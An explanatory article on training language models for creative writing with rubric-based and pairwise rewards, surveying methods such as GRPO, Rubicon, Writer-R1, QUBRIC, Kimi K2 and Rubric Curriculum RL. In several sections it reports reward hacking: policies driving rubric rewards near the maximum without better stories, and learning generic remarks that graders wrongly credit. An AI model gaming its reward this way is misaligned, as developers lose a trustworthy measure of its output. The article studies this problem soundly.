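# Can rubric rewards capture good creative writing?

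## How a rubric becomes a reward for writing

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and in the mid-2020s AI developers began to train language models with them. The model writes a text, a second model scores it against the rubric, and training adjusts the first model to produce more texts like those that scored well. Developers use the method mainly for tasks without an answer key. Among these, creative writing is especially hard to score this way, because readers disagree about what makes a story good and much of what they value is difficult to put into words.

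### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model first learns to predict which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. The result, called a base model, makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

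All of that further training is called post-training. In part of it, the model practises reproducing example answers token by token. Reinforcement learning instead works on whole responses. Lambert describes it as showing the model which of its own answers were better and which to avoid, without giving it a particular answer to copy.

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over the texts it may write. The model picks each token partly by chance, so four identical requests for a story produce four different drafts. The reward is a number that the training procedure assigns to a draft. Training shifts the distribution towards drafts with higher rewards, and the reward is its only measure of quality. Lambert calls the reward in preference training "at best a proxy objective", and the description applies equally well to rubric rewards.

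### Why mathematics has a checker and a story has none

In mathematics, the proxy can closely match the real goal. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a fixed function checks the model's answer and gives a set reward if it is correct and zero otherwise, however elegant the solution. For code, the check can be a set of unit tests, small programs that run the model's code and compare its output with the expected one.

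*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes the sample request "Write a story about a wise frog". A program can count the words in the story and confirm that a frog appears. Developers use such checks. For example, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, generated thousands of small Python tests for writing tasks with hard constraints. But a story can pass every test and still be dull. There is also no reference story to match, because a close match would count against a new story.

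Human judgments are also less consistent than unit test results. The labellers who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their comparisons covered a broad mix of tasks, of which story writing was only one. The gap also matters commercially, because open-ended generation, which includes fiction, advice and brainstorming, made up 56.4% of real use in a 2025 count cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026).

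### The rubric as a formula

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the rubric to educational measurement and describes four properties. The criteria are written in plain language, they have an explicit structure, they divide quality into independent units, and an evaluator can apply each one separately with repeatable results. The last two properties are hard to meet when judging a short story, because the tone of a sentence may depend on everything before it.

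The survey also distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide the assessment. An analytic rubric gives each dimension of quality its own graded score, while an atomic rubric turns every criterion into a yes-or-no question. A holistic judgement gives one verdict on the whole text, and Chen and colleagues treat it more as a forerunner of the rubric than as a rubric itself.

Huang and colleagues supply a compact notation. A rubric R is a set of K criteria, r₁ to r_K. Each criterion has:

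- a description of what to evaluate;
- an ordered set of score levels, each with a number attached;
- a weight w, which fixes how much the criterion counts.

A grader, meaning the language model that does the scoring (many papers say "judge"), reads the prompt x and the response y and returns K scores. The simplest way to turn them into a reward is a weighted sum:

R(y | x) = w₁·r₁(y | x) + w₂·r₂(y | x) + … + w_K·r_K(y | x)

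One of the rubrics that Huang and colleagues printed shows what goes into the formula for prose. It describes a simple, restrained style they call Plain Narrative and has three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The first covers voice and tone, with indicators such as "understated emotion". The second covers ideas, which should emerge from lived experience and not from lecturing. The third covers language, which should have short plain sentences, sensory detail and natural rhythm. The grader returns a score and a written reason for each criterion.

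Suppose a trainer weights voice at 0.5, ideas at 0.3 and language at 0.2 (these numbers are invented), and divides each score by five so that a perfect draft earns 1. The policy writes four drafts of one story.

| Draft | Voice (0.5) | Ideas (0.3) | Language (0.2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.70 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 |

B has the better voice, and C has the better ideas and sentences. The weights someone chose for these qualities give them the same total score. An editor might well prefer one without hesitation, but the reward is the same for both, so it can't reflect that preference.

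In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used seven to twenty yes-or-no criteria for each prompt and divided the weighted total by the sum of the weights, so that scores from long and short rubrics are comparable. They point out that a verifiable reward is then a special case with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a check against a known answer. They also tried giving the grader the whole list, with labels such as "Essential" and "Optional", and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall on medical and scientific questions, while hand-set weights could be brittle. The same may not hold for fiction, but the result suggests that adding up scores for separate criteria is itself a weak point.

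Huang and colleagues likewise treat the weighted sum only as a baseline. With a plain sum, a high score for tidy construction can make up for a lifeless voice. Their alternatives include a veto, under which failing one critical criterion cancels the rewards from all the others, and a saturation rule, under which further gains on a criterion count for less once its score is high.

### How the scores change the model

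A reward of 0.70 means little without a comparison. Many of the training methods in this literature compare each draft with others written for the same prompt, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the grader scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is each response's group-relative advantage.

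For the four drafts the mean is 0.70. The differences from it are −0.10, 0, 0 and +0.10, and the standard deviation is 0.071. The advantages are therefore:

- draft A: −1.41
- drafts B and C: 0
- draft D: +1.41

(The figure of 0.071 comes from dividing the squared differences by four, the number of drafts. Dividing by three, as statisticians often do with samples, would give advantages of ±1.22. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

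The update then makes each token of draft D somewhat more probable given the text before it, and each token of draft A somewhat less probable. Drafts B and C neither raise nor lower the probability of their tokens. A limit on the size of each step keeps the policy from shifting too far towards D at once, and the original method also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference version of itself. The policy then writes new drafts, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps. These steps need no human-written stories, because the policy learns from its own drafts and their scores.

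Those numbers alone determine how the update changes each draft's probability. The update does not use the separate scores for voice, ideas and language, or any comments the grader may have written about why D's ending works. Every token of D receives the same +1.41, so a stale simile in its second paragraph is reinforced as much as the sentence that most impressed the grader. Motwani and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem, which rubrics create by combining many judgements into one number.

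Because the advantage is relative, the best of four poor drafts still gets a positive advantage. If all four earn the same score, the policy learns nothing from them, so a criterion that every draft meets, or that every draft fails, has no influence on that round. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Had the drafts scored 0.699, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.701, the advantages would again have been −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. A difference that small is very likely noise in the grader, yet it would change the policy as much as a real difference in quality. Motwani and colleagues train with a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division. The advantages would then be −0.10, 0, 0 and +0.10 in the original example, but only −0.001, 0, 0 and +0.001 in this one.

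The method also depends on what the policy already writes. A criterion for sly humour has no effect until some draft contains a little sly humour for the grader to reward. *DeepSeekMath* reported a similar pattern in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the most common answer among many attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not rise. The paper interpreted this to mean that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had not improved its fundamental ability. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of mathematics problems in early 2024, so it may not generalise to creative writing.

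### Two other sources of reward

Before rubrics, the reward for open-ended tasks usually came from a scalar reward model. For InstructGPT, human labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a model to predict their preferences as a single score for each response, without reasons. Wolfe's overview of the field, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, notes that this approach leaves the preferences implicit in a large dataset, and that developers cannot isolate one quality and adjust it.

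In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads two drafts and picks the better one. A draft's reward can be the share of its comparisons that it wins. Scoring separate criteria is optional because the grader can compare the drafts as wholes.

### Three claims in one

The qualities discussed below are style (the choice and arrangement of words), voice (the sense of a particular person speaking), originality, and emotional resonance (the effect of a text on its reader's feelings). The claim that a rubric can capture any of these combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that someone can state the quality as a criterion, that a grader can recognise it in a text, and that a policy trained against that criterion still produces writing with the quality.

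It is hard to state in a rubric what makes writing good. The Plain Narrative rubric has concrete indicators, but its guiding principle is that a response should "feel right", which leaves the grader to decide what that means. Language models write many of the rubrics now in use. Chen and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of 1,147 difficult comparisons, graders judged 27% more accurately on average with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones, which put more weight on surface features such as format and length. The benchmark covers general tasks rather than fiction, but there is no obvious reason to expect fiction to be easier.

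A grader might recognise a quality in writing that nobody has managed to put into words. The method rests on the hope that judging is easier than writing. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, write several stories for each prompt and pick their own best through pairwise comparisons. The chosen stories beat single drafts more than half the time, and the margin grew with the number of stories to choose from. However, another language model, GPT-5.2, decided which stories won. The experiment therefore shows that small graders and a large one agree to some extent about stories, but not whether human readers would agree with either.

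Training changes the texts that the grader has to score. A grader that is reliable on a policy's first drafts may be much less reliable after a thousand updates, each of which favoured whatever the grader scored highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write fiction against a fixed rubric, its reward climbed steadily almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-5.2, fluctuated and stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

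## Training models on written criteria

Motwani and colleagues trained their fiction model against one fixed rubric, and the model soon stopped improving. Other projects have put far more work into their criteria and report models that write better, at least by the measures they chose. Before these projects, researchers used human readers to test whether a list of questions can measure a story at all.

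### Fourteen questions about a short story

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) turned expert opinion about fiction into a checklist. They drew on the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a psychological test that scores people on fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. They also drew on the Consensual Assessment Technique, which holds that the best measure of a creative work is the collective judgement of experts in its field. So they asked eight writers and teachers of writing to suggest ways of measuring the four Torrance qualities in a short story. They merged the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no questions, which they named the Torrance Test of Creative Writing.

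Some of the questions concern craft, such as whether the pace suits the story or the ending feels "natural and earned". Others concern qualities that people often say can't be specified, such as whether the story avoids cliché, whether an unlikeable character's point of view is convincing, and whether there is a second meaning beneath the surface.

Ten further experts applied the 14-question test to 48 stories without knowing who had written them. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*. For each of these, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote a story of similar length from a one-sentence plot summary. Three experts read each story and gave a reason for every answer. On average, the New Yorker stories passed 84.7% of the questions, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. The experts also ranked the stories by preference and put the New Yorker story first 89% of the time, which agreed with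 the test results.

The experts agreed moderately on individual questions, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Agreement was highest, at 0.66, on the questions about subtext and about whether the story leaves its reader with an original idea. It was joint lowest, at 0.27, on coherence, which sounds easier to check. Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared the total number of tests each expert said a story passed, and these totals correlated at 0.69. They recommend having one expert answer all 14 questions about a story, because the total is more reproducible than any single answer.

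The wide gap in quality between the two groups of stories probably helped the experts agree. The New Yorker stories passed the subtext question 88.9% of the time, and no model's stories passed it more than 11.1% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the grader has to distinguish between several drafts by the same policy, which are much more alike, and experts might agree far less about those.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried the same three language models as graders. Each model first listed the relevant elements of the story, then answered yes or no. Their agreement with the majority of the experts averaged 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude, which is no better than chance. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so this result is weak evidence about current graders. The finding about human experts is less dated. They could put their standards into words,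 and other experts who had not helped write the questions could apply them with some consistency.

Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist reflects a particular taste. Their panel came from "highbrow" literary fiction. Some of the questions favour multiple perspectives or formal invention, which counts against stories with one viewpoint and writers who work skilfully within a traditional form. A model trained with the checklist as a reward would learn these preferences too.

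### Ten thousand rubrics and five thousand prompts

In August 2025, Huang and colleagues published what they described as the largest attempt yet to train a model on written criteria. Their system, Rubicon, contains more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models, or both together. Some rubrics apply to a whole dataset, others to one type of task or a single prompt.

The team wrote the criteria first and then looked for prompts to match. For creativity and empathy, experts chose the dimensions to evaluate, annotators picked out examples that showed them, and the team generated writing tasks from those examples. They tested each set of rubrics before adding it to the training. The policy could easily exploit a single rubric, but adding rubrics indiscriminately brought little improvement. To filter the prompts, the team had the starting model answer each one and graders score the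 answers. They dropped prompts with very high scores, which offered little to learn, and those with very low scores, which were often faulty. They used only about 5,000 items for training, from a pool of over 900,000.

Their general rubric for creative and empathetic responses has three broad criteria: the connection with the user, the value of the ideas, and the quality of the composition. They instruct the grader to treat substance and style as inseparable. The rubric therefore keeps much of the holistic judgement, because each of the grader's three scores assesses the whole response.

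Huang and colleagues compared the trained model with its starting point, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Ability tested | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | Creative writing | 77.82 | 81.89 | +4.07 |
| WritingBench | Writing in many genres | 75.65 | 80.11 | +4.46 |
| Judgemark v2 | Judging writing | 56.20 | 69.20 | +13.00 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence | 73.35 | 79.55 | +6.20 |
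| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 83.55 | 81.70 | −1.85 |
| Collie | Writing under constraints | 35.77 | 40.27 | +4.50 |
| IFScale | Following many instructions at once | 54.68 | 60.79 | +6.11 |
| Average | | 65.29 | 70.50 | +5.21 |

The paper leads with an average gain of 5.21 points, which it reports as 5.2%. More than a third of that gain comes from Judgemark, which measures how well a model judges writing, not how well it writes. The first stage of training also aimed to make the model a better critic, so the improvement on Judgemark is less surprising. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points.

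Still, with only 5,000 training samples, the model improved by more than four points on both writing benchmarks. It overtook DeepSeek-V3, which has over twenty times as many parameters and scored 80.10 and 74.08.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the rubrics, because the paper compares the trained model with the model before training and has no run that uses the same prompts with a different reward. Huang and colleagues also had people score responses at scale, and found that standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect those scores. They conclude that the benchmarks are inadequate, which may well be right. If so, a four-point gain on such a benchmark is weak evidence that readers would prefer the new model's stories.

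### A rubric the writer can read

In the training described so far, only the grader needs the rubric. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) also gives it to the writing model, appending it to the request before the model starts writing.

They also split rubric writing into steps. A language model reads the request and proposes 15 to 20 dimensions of quality, at least half of them specific to that request, with a reason for each and the evidence a grader should look for. It then merges overlapping dimensions until 5 to 8 remain, because two criteria that measure the same thing would give it double weight. Finally, it describes 5 to 8 levels of performance for each dimension, from clear failure to full success, with observable differences between neighbouring levels.

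Each level covers two points, so a dimension with five levels has a maximum of 10 and a dimension with eight levels has a maximum of 16. The reward is the total of the points divided by the total of the maxima:

r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / (max₁ + max₂ + … + max_K)

An eight-level dimension therefore counts 1.6 times as much as a five-level one. This weight depends on how many levels the language model happened to describe, not on a deliberate choice.

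Zhao and colleagues expanded 6,000 writing prompts to 19,000 for training. They used Qwen3-32B to rewrite the prompts, create the rubrics, write five candidate answers to each of 15,000 prompts and choose the best answer using that prompt's rubric. They first trained two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to imitate the chosen answers, then trained them with reinforcement learning on the remaining 4,000 or so prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. They also trained another small model, RubricGen-4B, to write rubrics for new requests, so that the writing models still receive a rubric when a user supplies only the request.

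On WritingBench, the benchmark's own grader scored the models much higher after training. In the Literature and Art domain, the 4B model gained 0.20 and reached 0.84, while the 8B model gained 0.18 and reached 0.88. Across all six domains they scored 0.863 and 0.871, slightly above the 0.859 of Kimi-K2, the best of the much larger general models in the comparison.

To find out whether the three-step construction was worth the trouble, Zhao and colleagues repeated the process with rubrics that Qwen3-32B had written in a single call. The results for the 4B model were:

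| Training | All domains | Literature and Art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation, no rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Imitation, one-call rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, one-call rubrics | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Imitation, three-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, three-step rubrics | 0.863 | 0.84 |

This is some of the best evidence that the quality of the criteria matters. After imitation, the model scored 0.006 lower with one-call rubrics than with no rubrics, a gap that could easily be noise. With three-step rubrics, it scored 0.097 higher than with one-call rubrics, and the lead was just as large after reinforcement learning.

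Imitation accounted for 0.135 of the total gain of 0.182 over all domains, so reinforcement learning added much less. Literature and Art is a partial exception. Reinforcement learning on the one-call rubrics added 0.13 there, which raised the score to the level the better rubrics had reached with imitation alone. But the experiment didn't include reinforcement learning without rubrics, so it can't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of reinforcement learning itself.

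Some of the benefit may also come from reading the criteria. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues let several larger models revise their drafts up to four times using feedback from a rubric, without changing the models' weights. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 when it answered directly, 0.838 with feedback from human-curated rubrics, and 0.864 with feedback from RubricGen-4B's criteria. The last score is about the same as the trained 4B writer's.

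Zhao and colleagues then had four experts score anonymised responses. The experts' scores rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4B model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the 8B model. Such human checks are rare in the literature, and this one makes it unlikely that the gains come from one grader's quirks. However, the experts had to use the same criteria, scale and method of adding up scores as the language models, so their results show that people who apply those criteria also see an improvement. The experts had no way to record that a story was lifeless in a way the criteria didn't cover.

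Zhao and colleagues published scores by domain for three of the other graders, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2. All three still scored the trained models above the originals, but each gave both trained models their lowest score in Literature and Art. The benchmark's own grader had scored the 8B model as high in that domain as in any other. Under GLM-5.1, the harshest of the three, the 4B model's score in Literature and Art rose only from 0.388 to 0.480 with training, below the 0.529 of an older writing model, LongWriter-Zero-32B.

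### Open prompts produce vague criteria

Gunjal and colleagues list four requirements for a good rubric. It should draw on expert knowledge, cover the different aspects of quality, and weight them by importance, and a grader should be able to assess each item on its own, without outside context or specialist knowledge. The last requirement is the hardest to meet for fiction. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) draw a distinction in *QUBRIC* that explains why.

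Zhang and colleagues call a criterion constitutive if the grader needs only the criterion and the response to apply it. For example, if a criterion requires the response to explain that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding, the grader only has to check whether that explanation is there. A presupposing criterion, such as one that requires a "scientifically accurate" explanation, leaves the grader to work out what would satisfy it. When Zhang and colleagues compared four graders with a fifth, average agreement (kappa) was 0.72 on constitutive criteria and 0.61 on presupposing ones, although they had only 59 presupposing criteria.

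Most of the Torrance questions are presupposing in this sense. They leave the grader to work out, for example, whether an ending feels earned. A constitutive version for a particular story might require the last scene to return to the letter the narrator never posted. Any grader could check that, but the criterion would fit only one story, and a draft could meet it with a clumsy ending.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to broad prompts. A request such as "explain machine learning" has so many good answers that a rubric must either be vague or leave most of them out. They therefore have a language model rewrite each prompt as a specific scenario in which one or two key points form the only valid core answer. The language model then compares a stronger model's response with one from the model being trained, and writes criteria for what the latter missed. They keep only the prompts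 on which the model being trained passes between 20% and 50% of the time.

The training data was a general set of 8,000 instruction prompts. Given that, the results are striking on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard, a benchmark that compares responses in pairs.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.6 |
| Scalar reward model, with length penalty | 42.3 |
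| Rubrics on the original prompts | 51.2 |
| Rewritten prompts, criteria without the comparison | 53.9 |
| Full QUBRIC method | 58.9 |

Rubrics on the original prompts did not raise the score here, and the gap between training reward and held-out reward widened, which suggests that the policy was fitting the rubrics rather than improving. Better-made criteria raised the score by more than seven points. Training with the scalar reward model gave a worse result than no reinforcement learning, although Zhang and colleagues describe that baseline as unstable in their setup because its responses kept growing longer.

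The remedy doesn't carry over easily to fiction. A request for a story about grief has no single valid answer with key points to list, and if a developer narrowed the request until it had one, it would no longer be a request for a story. The step that compares two responses could carry over. A rubric might list what a better writer's draft does that the policy's draft does not. The policy would then learn to match that one writer, so the choice of writer would matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues used language models as the better writer.

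### Losing the criteria in the sum

Adding up scores loses information even when the criteria are well made. In the earlier example, draft B had the better voice and draft C had the better ideas and language, but both received a total of 0.70.

Besides the veto and the saturation rule, Huang and colleagues describe two ways to refine the sum. One is an interaction term, which adds or subtracts reward when two qualities occur together. Suppose the trainer adds 0.1 × ideas × language, where 0.1 is an invented weight and each score is divided by five as before. Draft B gains 0.036 and draft C gains 0.064, so C now leads by 0.764 to 0.736. The term breaks the tie only because the trainer decided to reward good ideas in good sentences, and an editor who preferred B for its voice would need a different formula.

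The other refinement widens the gaps between high scores, which helps late in training, when the grader scores most drafts near the top. It also amplifies any noise in those scores. Huang and colleagues describe all of these devices in words and report no experiment that isolates what each one contributes.

*CriPO* (2026) keeps GRPO and adds a second signal through self-distillation, in which the model learns from a version of itself that is given the rubric. Differences between the two versions' next-word probabilities indicate where the criteria bear on the text. The method uses this signal only for targeted corrections, because the signal can be unreliable on its own. One danger is entropy collapse, in which the policy loses most of the randomness in its choices. That would be a serious problem in creative writing, where variety between drafts is one of the goals.

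There is disagreement about whether literary quality belongs to individual words or to the whole response. A training signal for individual words can help if a stale simile spoils one sentence. Zhao and colleagues argue that judgements about organisation or consistency concern the whole response, not necessarily any particular token. They therefore used Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a relative of GRPO that adjusts for a whole response at a time. Voice could plausibly be a property of individual words or of the whole, since a reader may notice it in one odd word or only after several pages.

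All of these methods assume that each criterion is scored correctly. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an error called "Vacuous Credit", in which the grader accepts a generic statement in place of what the criterion requires. Suppose a criterion requires that a widower's grief show in what he does. One draft has him lay two places at the table, while another says that grief filled every corner of the house. If the grader passes both, the second draft earns the same reward on that criterion and may score higher on the others. When this happens across many groups of drafts, the policy learns to write such remarks. To prevent this, *MetaRubric* requires evidence from the response before a criterion earns credit, and revises the rubrics at intervals during training.

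### Creative quality against constraints

Code can replace the grader for some criteria, which removes the error of accepting a vague remark as meeting the criterion. One of Rubicon's Python checks confirms that the text is a single passage and awards a point if the word "education" appears. A program like this takes little compute and always produces the same score for the same text.

Rewarding a model for meeting written constraints can make its creative writing worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a model trained on constraints that a program can check. Its score on IFEval, which tests such constraints, rose from 84.0 to 89.4, but its creative writing score fell from 51.6 to 42.5. This 9.1-point drop was larger than the creative writing gain from the full QUBRIC method.

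Huang and colleagues found that training for creativity and empathy can weaken instruction following, and vice versa, which they call the "seesaw effect". When they trained only on rubrics for creativity and empathy, the model lost 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie. When they trained only on rubrics for following instructions, it lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. Training on every kind of task in one run often lowered overall performance.

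The way a trainer combines rubric scores affects whether strength on one criterion can make up for failure on another. If a word limit carries a veto, a draft that breaks it scores zero, however strong its voice. But when every draft in a group breaks the limit, they all score zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A veto therefore works best once the policy can already meet the constraint some of the time.

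Huang and colleagues trained their model in two stages. The first focused on instructions and constraints, using program checks and fixed rubrics. Creative and social tasks came second, with reference answers and criteria for each prompt. They present this as a practical compromise rather than a definitive solution. The final model kept its gains in writing and scored 4.50 points higher on Collie, but it still lost 1.85 points on IFEval.

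## Comparing whole texts instead of adding up scores

The training methods described so far give each draft its own score. Another approach is to show the grader two drafts and ask which is better. A grader that can't decide whether a story's voice deserves a 3 or a 4 may still easily choose the better of two stories.

Scores are useful only if the grader applies the scale consistently, so that a 4 means the same for one story as for the next, while comparing stories only requires putting them in order. People seem able to rank creative work with some consistency. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose. This research doesn't show that ranking is more reliable than scoring, but training experiments with language models give some evidence that it is.

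In a holistic comparison, the grader decides which draft is better overall by its own standards. In a criterion-guided comparison, the grader decides which draft better meets a given criterion or rubric. Criterion-guided comparison still requires someone to state what good writing is, but the grader no longer has to give each draft a numerical score.

### Turning verdicts into a reward

Reinforcement learning still needs a number for each draft. Motwani and colleagues use the win rate. With G drafts and every pair compared, it is:

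R(yᵢ) = (number of drafts that yᵢ beats) / (G − 1)

In the earlier example, the rubric gave drafts B and C the same total, 0.70. Suppose a grader compares the four drafts instead, and prefers B to C for its voice.

| Draft | Beats | Reward | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | −0.50 |
| B | A, C | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| C | A | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| D | A, B, C | 1 | +0.50 |

The update now makes B more probable and C less probable.

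The average reward is always 0.5, because every win for one draft is a loss for another. A policy therefore can't raise its average reward as it could with a fixed rubric. But the average also stays at 0.5 when the stories improve, so developers need a separate test to measure progress.

A win rate also ignores how much better one draft is than another. If four drafts were almost equally good, the best and worst could still receive +0.50 and −0.50, even if the grader was close to guessing. The grader's verdicts can also be inconsistent. It might prefer B to C, C to D and D to B, and all three to A. Each of those three would have a win rate of 0.67, so the policy would learn only to avoid A.

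The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of drafts. Four drafts need 6, eight need 28 and sixteen need 120. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a tournament could produce much the same ranking with fewer. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using the policy's own responses as changing reference points. Its grader is a separate generative reward model, which Motwani and colleagues note requires human preference data and a stronger teacher model. The general part of its rubric covers qualities such as relevance and following instructions, which would suit almost any task. Other researchers have applied pairwise rewards to long-form writing, with a filter that favours the prompts from which the policy can learn most.

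### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

In its technical report *Kimi K2* (July 2025), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI describes using comparisons to train a much larger language model, with about a trillion parameters. The team used verifiable rewards for mathematics and code. For tasks that rely on subjective preferences, including creative writing, they had the model compare its own responses, a method they call the Self-Critique Rubric Reward.

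The team first taught the model to judge by adding public and in-house preference data to the imitation stage. During reinforcement learning, K2 then serves as both writer and critic. As writer, it produces several responses to a prompt. As critic, it compares them in pairs and ranks them, using three groups of rubrics:

- Core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone that avoids flattery and comments about the request itself.
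- Prescriptive rubrics, which aim to prevent reward hacking, forbid the model to open with praise for the user or the question, or to explain why its own response is good.
- Human annotators wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

The critic may weigh the rubrics, even those the team marks as mandatory, against what *Kimi K2* calls its "internal priors". The ranking therefore combines written criteria with an unwritten holistic judgement. The training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, much as GRPO does, but the description of the method gives no formula for turning the ranking into a reward.

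A fixed critic could fall behind as the writing model changes, so the team keeps updating the critic during training with the model's responses to tasks that have verifiable rewards. They argue that this grounds the critic's more subjective judgements in objective results and keeps its standards in step with the model. For fiction, this assumes that practice at recognising a correct proof or a working program also helps the critic recognise a good story. The two skills may have little in common, and a critic could become better at mathematics while its judgement of prose stayed the same or got worse.

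The team also samples creative responses at a high temperature early in training. This makes unlikely words more probable, so the critic has more varied drafts to compare. Later, the team lowers the temperature to make the output more reliable.

The report acknowledges a likely side effect of its rules. They discourage hedging and disclaimers, and favour a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation or an explanation, so the critic may prefer confident responses even where the subject is ambiguous, and the model may overstate its certainty. The warning concerns an assistant's answers, but the same preference could harm fiction, which often depends on open endings and narrators who are unsure of themselves. None of the core or prescriptive rubrics mentions plot, voice or imagery, so any criteria specific to stories would have to come from the human-written rubrics, which the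 report does not print.

K2 won 85.0% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where another language model chooses the winner. That figure reflects all of K2's training, so it can't show how much the self-critique reward contributed.

### Adding criteria one at a time

Motwani and colleagues presented Rubric Curriculum RL (RcRL) at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They used much smaller models, which allowed them to test the parts of the method separately. The grader is a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each of 200 prompts, the policy writes eight stories, and the grader compares every pair on one criterion at a time.

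The list of criteria grows during training. At first the grader considers only whether a story follows the prompt. After 100 steps it also considers plot, then character, tension, "show, don't tell", emotional resonance, thematic subtlety, pacing, atmosphere, dialogue, and openings and endings. Voice and style come twelfth, and originality last. The newest criterion always carries half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. At step 250, character counts for one half, and plot and prompt alignment for one quarter each. In the final stage, originality counts for one half, and each of the other twelve criteria, including voice, counts for 1/24.

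Motwani and colleagues chose 100 steps based on an experiment in which they trained several models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. The models kept improving on their own criterion throughout, but the overall quality of their stories rose until about step 100 and then fell. RcRL therefore introduces a new criterion at about the point where further training on the old one starts to lower the stories' overall quality.

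Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one by the trained Qwen3-4B and one by the original model, shown in random order. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time and were unanimous on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had independently chosen the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, they would have been unanimous on only about 38% of pairs, so they were responding to the same differences between the stories.

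The evidence for improvement past 1,000 steps is weaker. Over five training runs, the win rate against the original model reached about 75% by step 1,300, but GPT-5.2 judged those comparisons. The human annotators compared the trained model only with the original. They did not compare early and late versions of it, or RcRL against training with a fixed rubric, so the human study does not show whether the later steps or the changing rubric helped.

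GPT-5.2 also judged versions of the method with parts removed, on a set of prompts called FictionBench:

| How the grader judges | When the criteria apply | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each story | All at once | 57.5% |
| Scores each story | One added at a time | 55.7% |
| Compares pairs | All at once | 69.6% |
| Compares pairs | One added at a time | 73.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the comparisons. Switching from scores to comparisons adds 12.1 points when the criteria all apply at once. Introducing the criteria gradually adds another 4.3 points with comparisons, but nothing with scores. Three runs that introduced the criteria in random order reached 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, so changing the order made a difference of up to 7.1 points, more than the gain from introducing the criteria gradually. The planned progression from basic to advanced craft was no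 better than a random order.

The gradual schedule may help variety more than quality. The policy's entropy, or randomness, ended at 93% of its starting value with RcRL and at 73% with a fixed rubric and scores. With comparisons but no schedule, entropy fell to 83% within 300 steps.

Comparisons and scores can also disagree when they come from the same grader. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of three graders on Creative Writing v3, chose the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the original model's stories (40.0 against 40.8).

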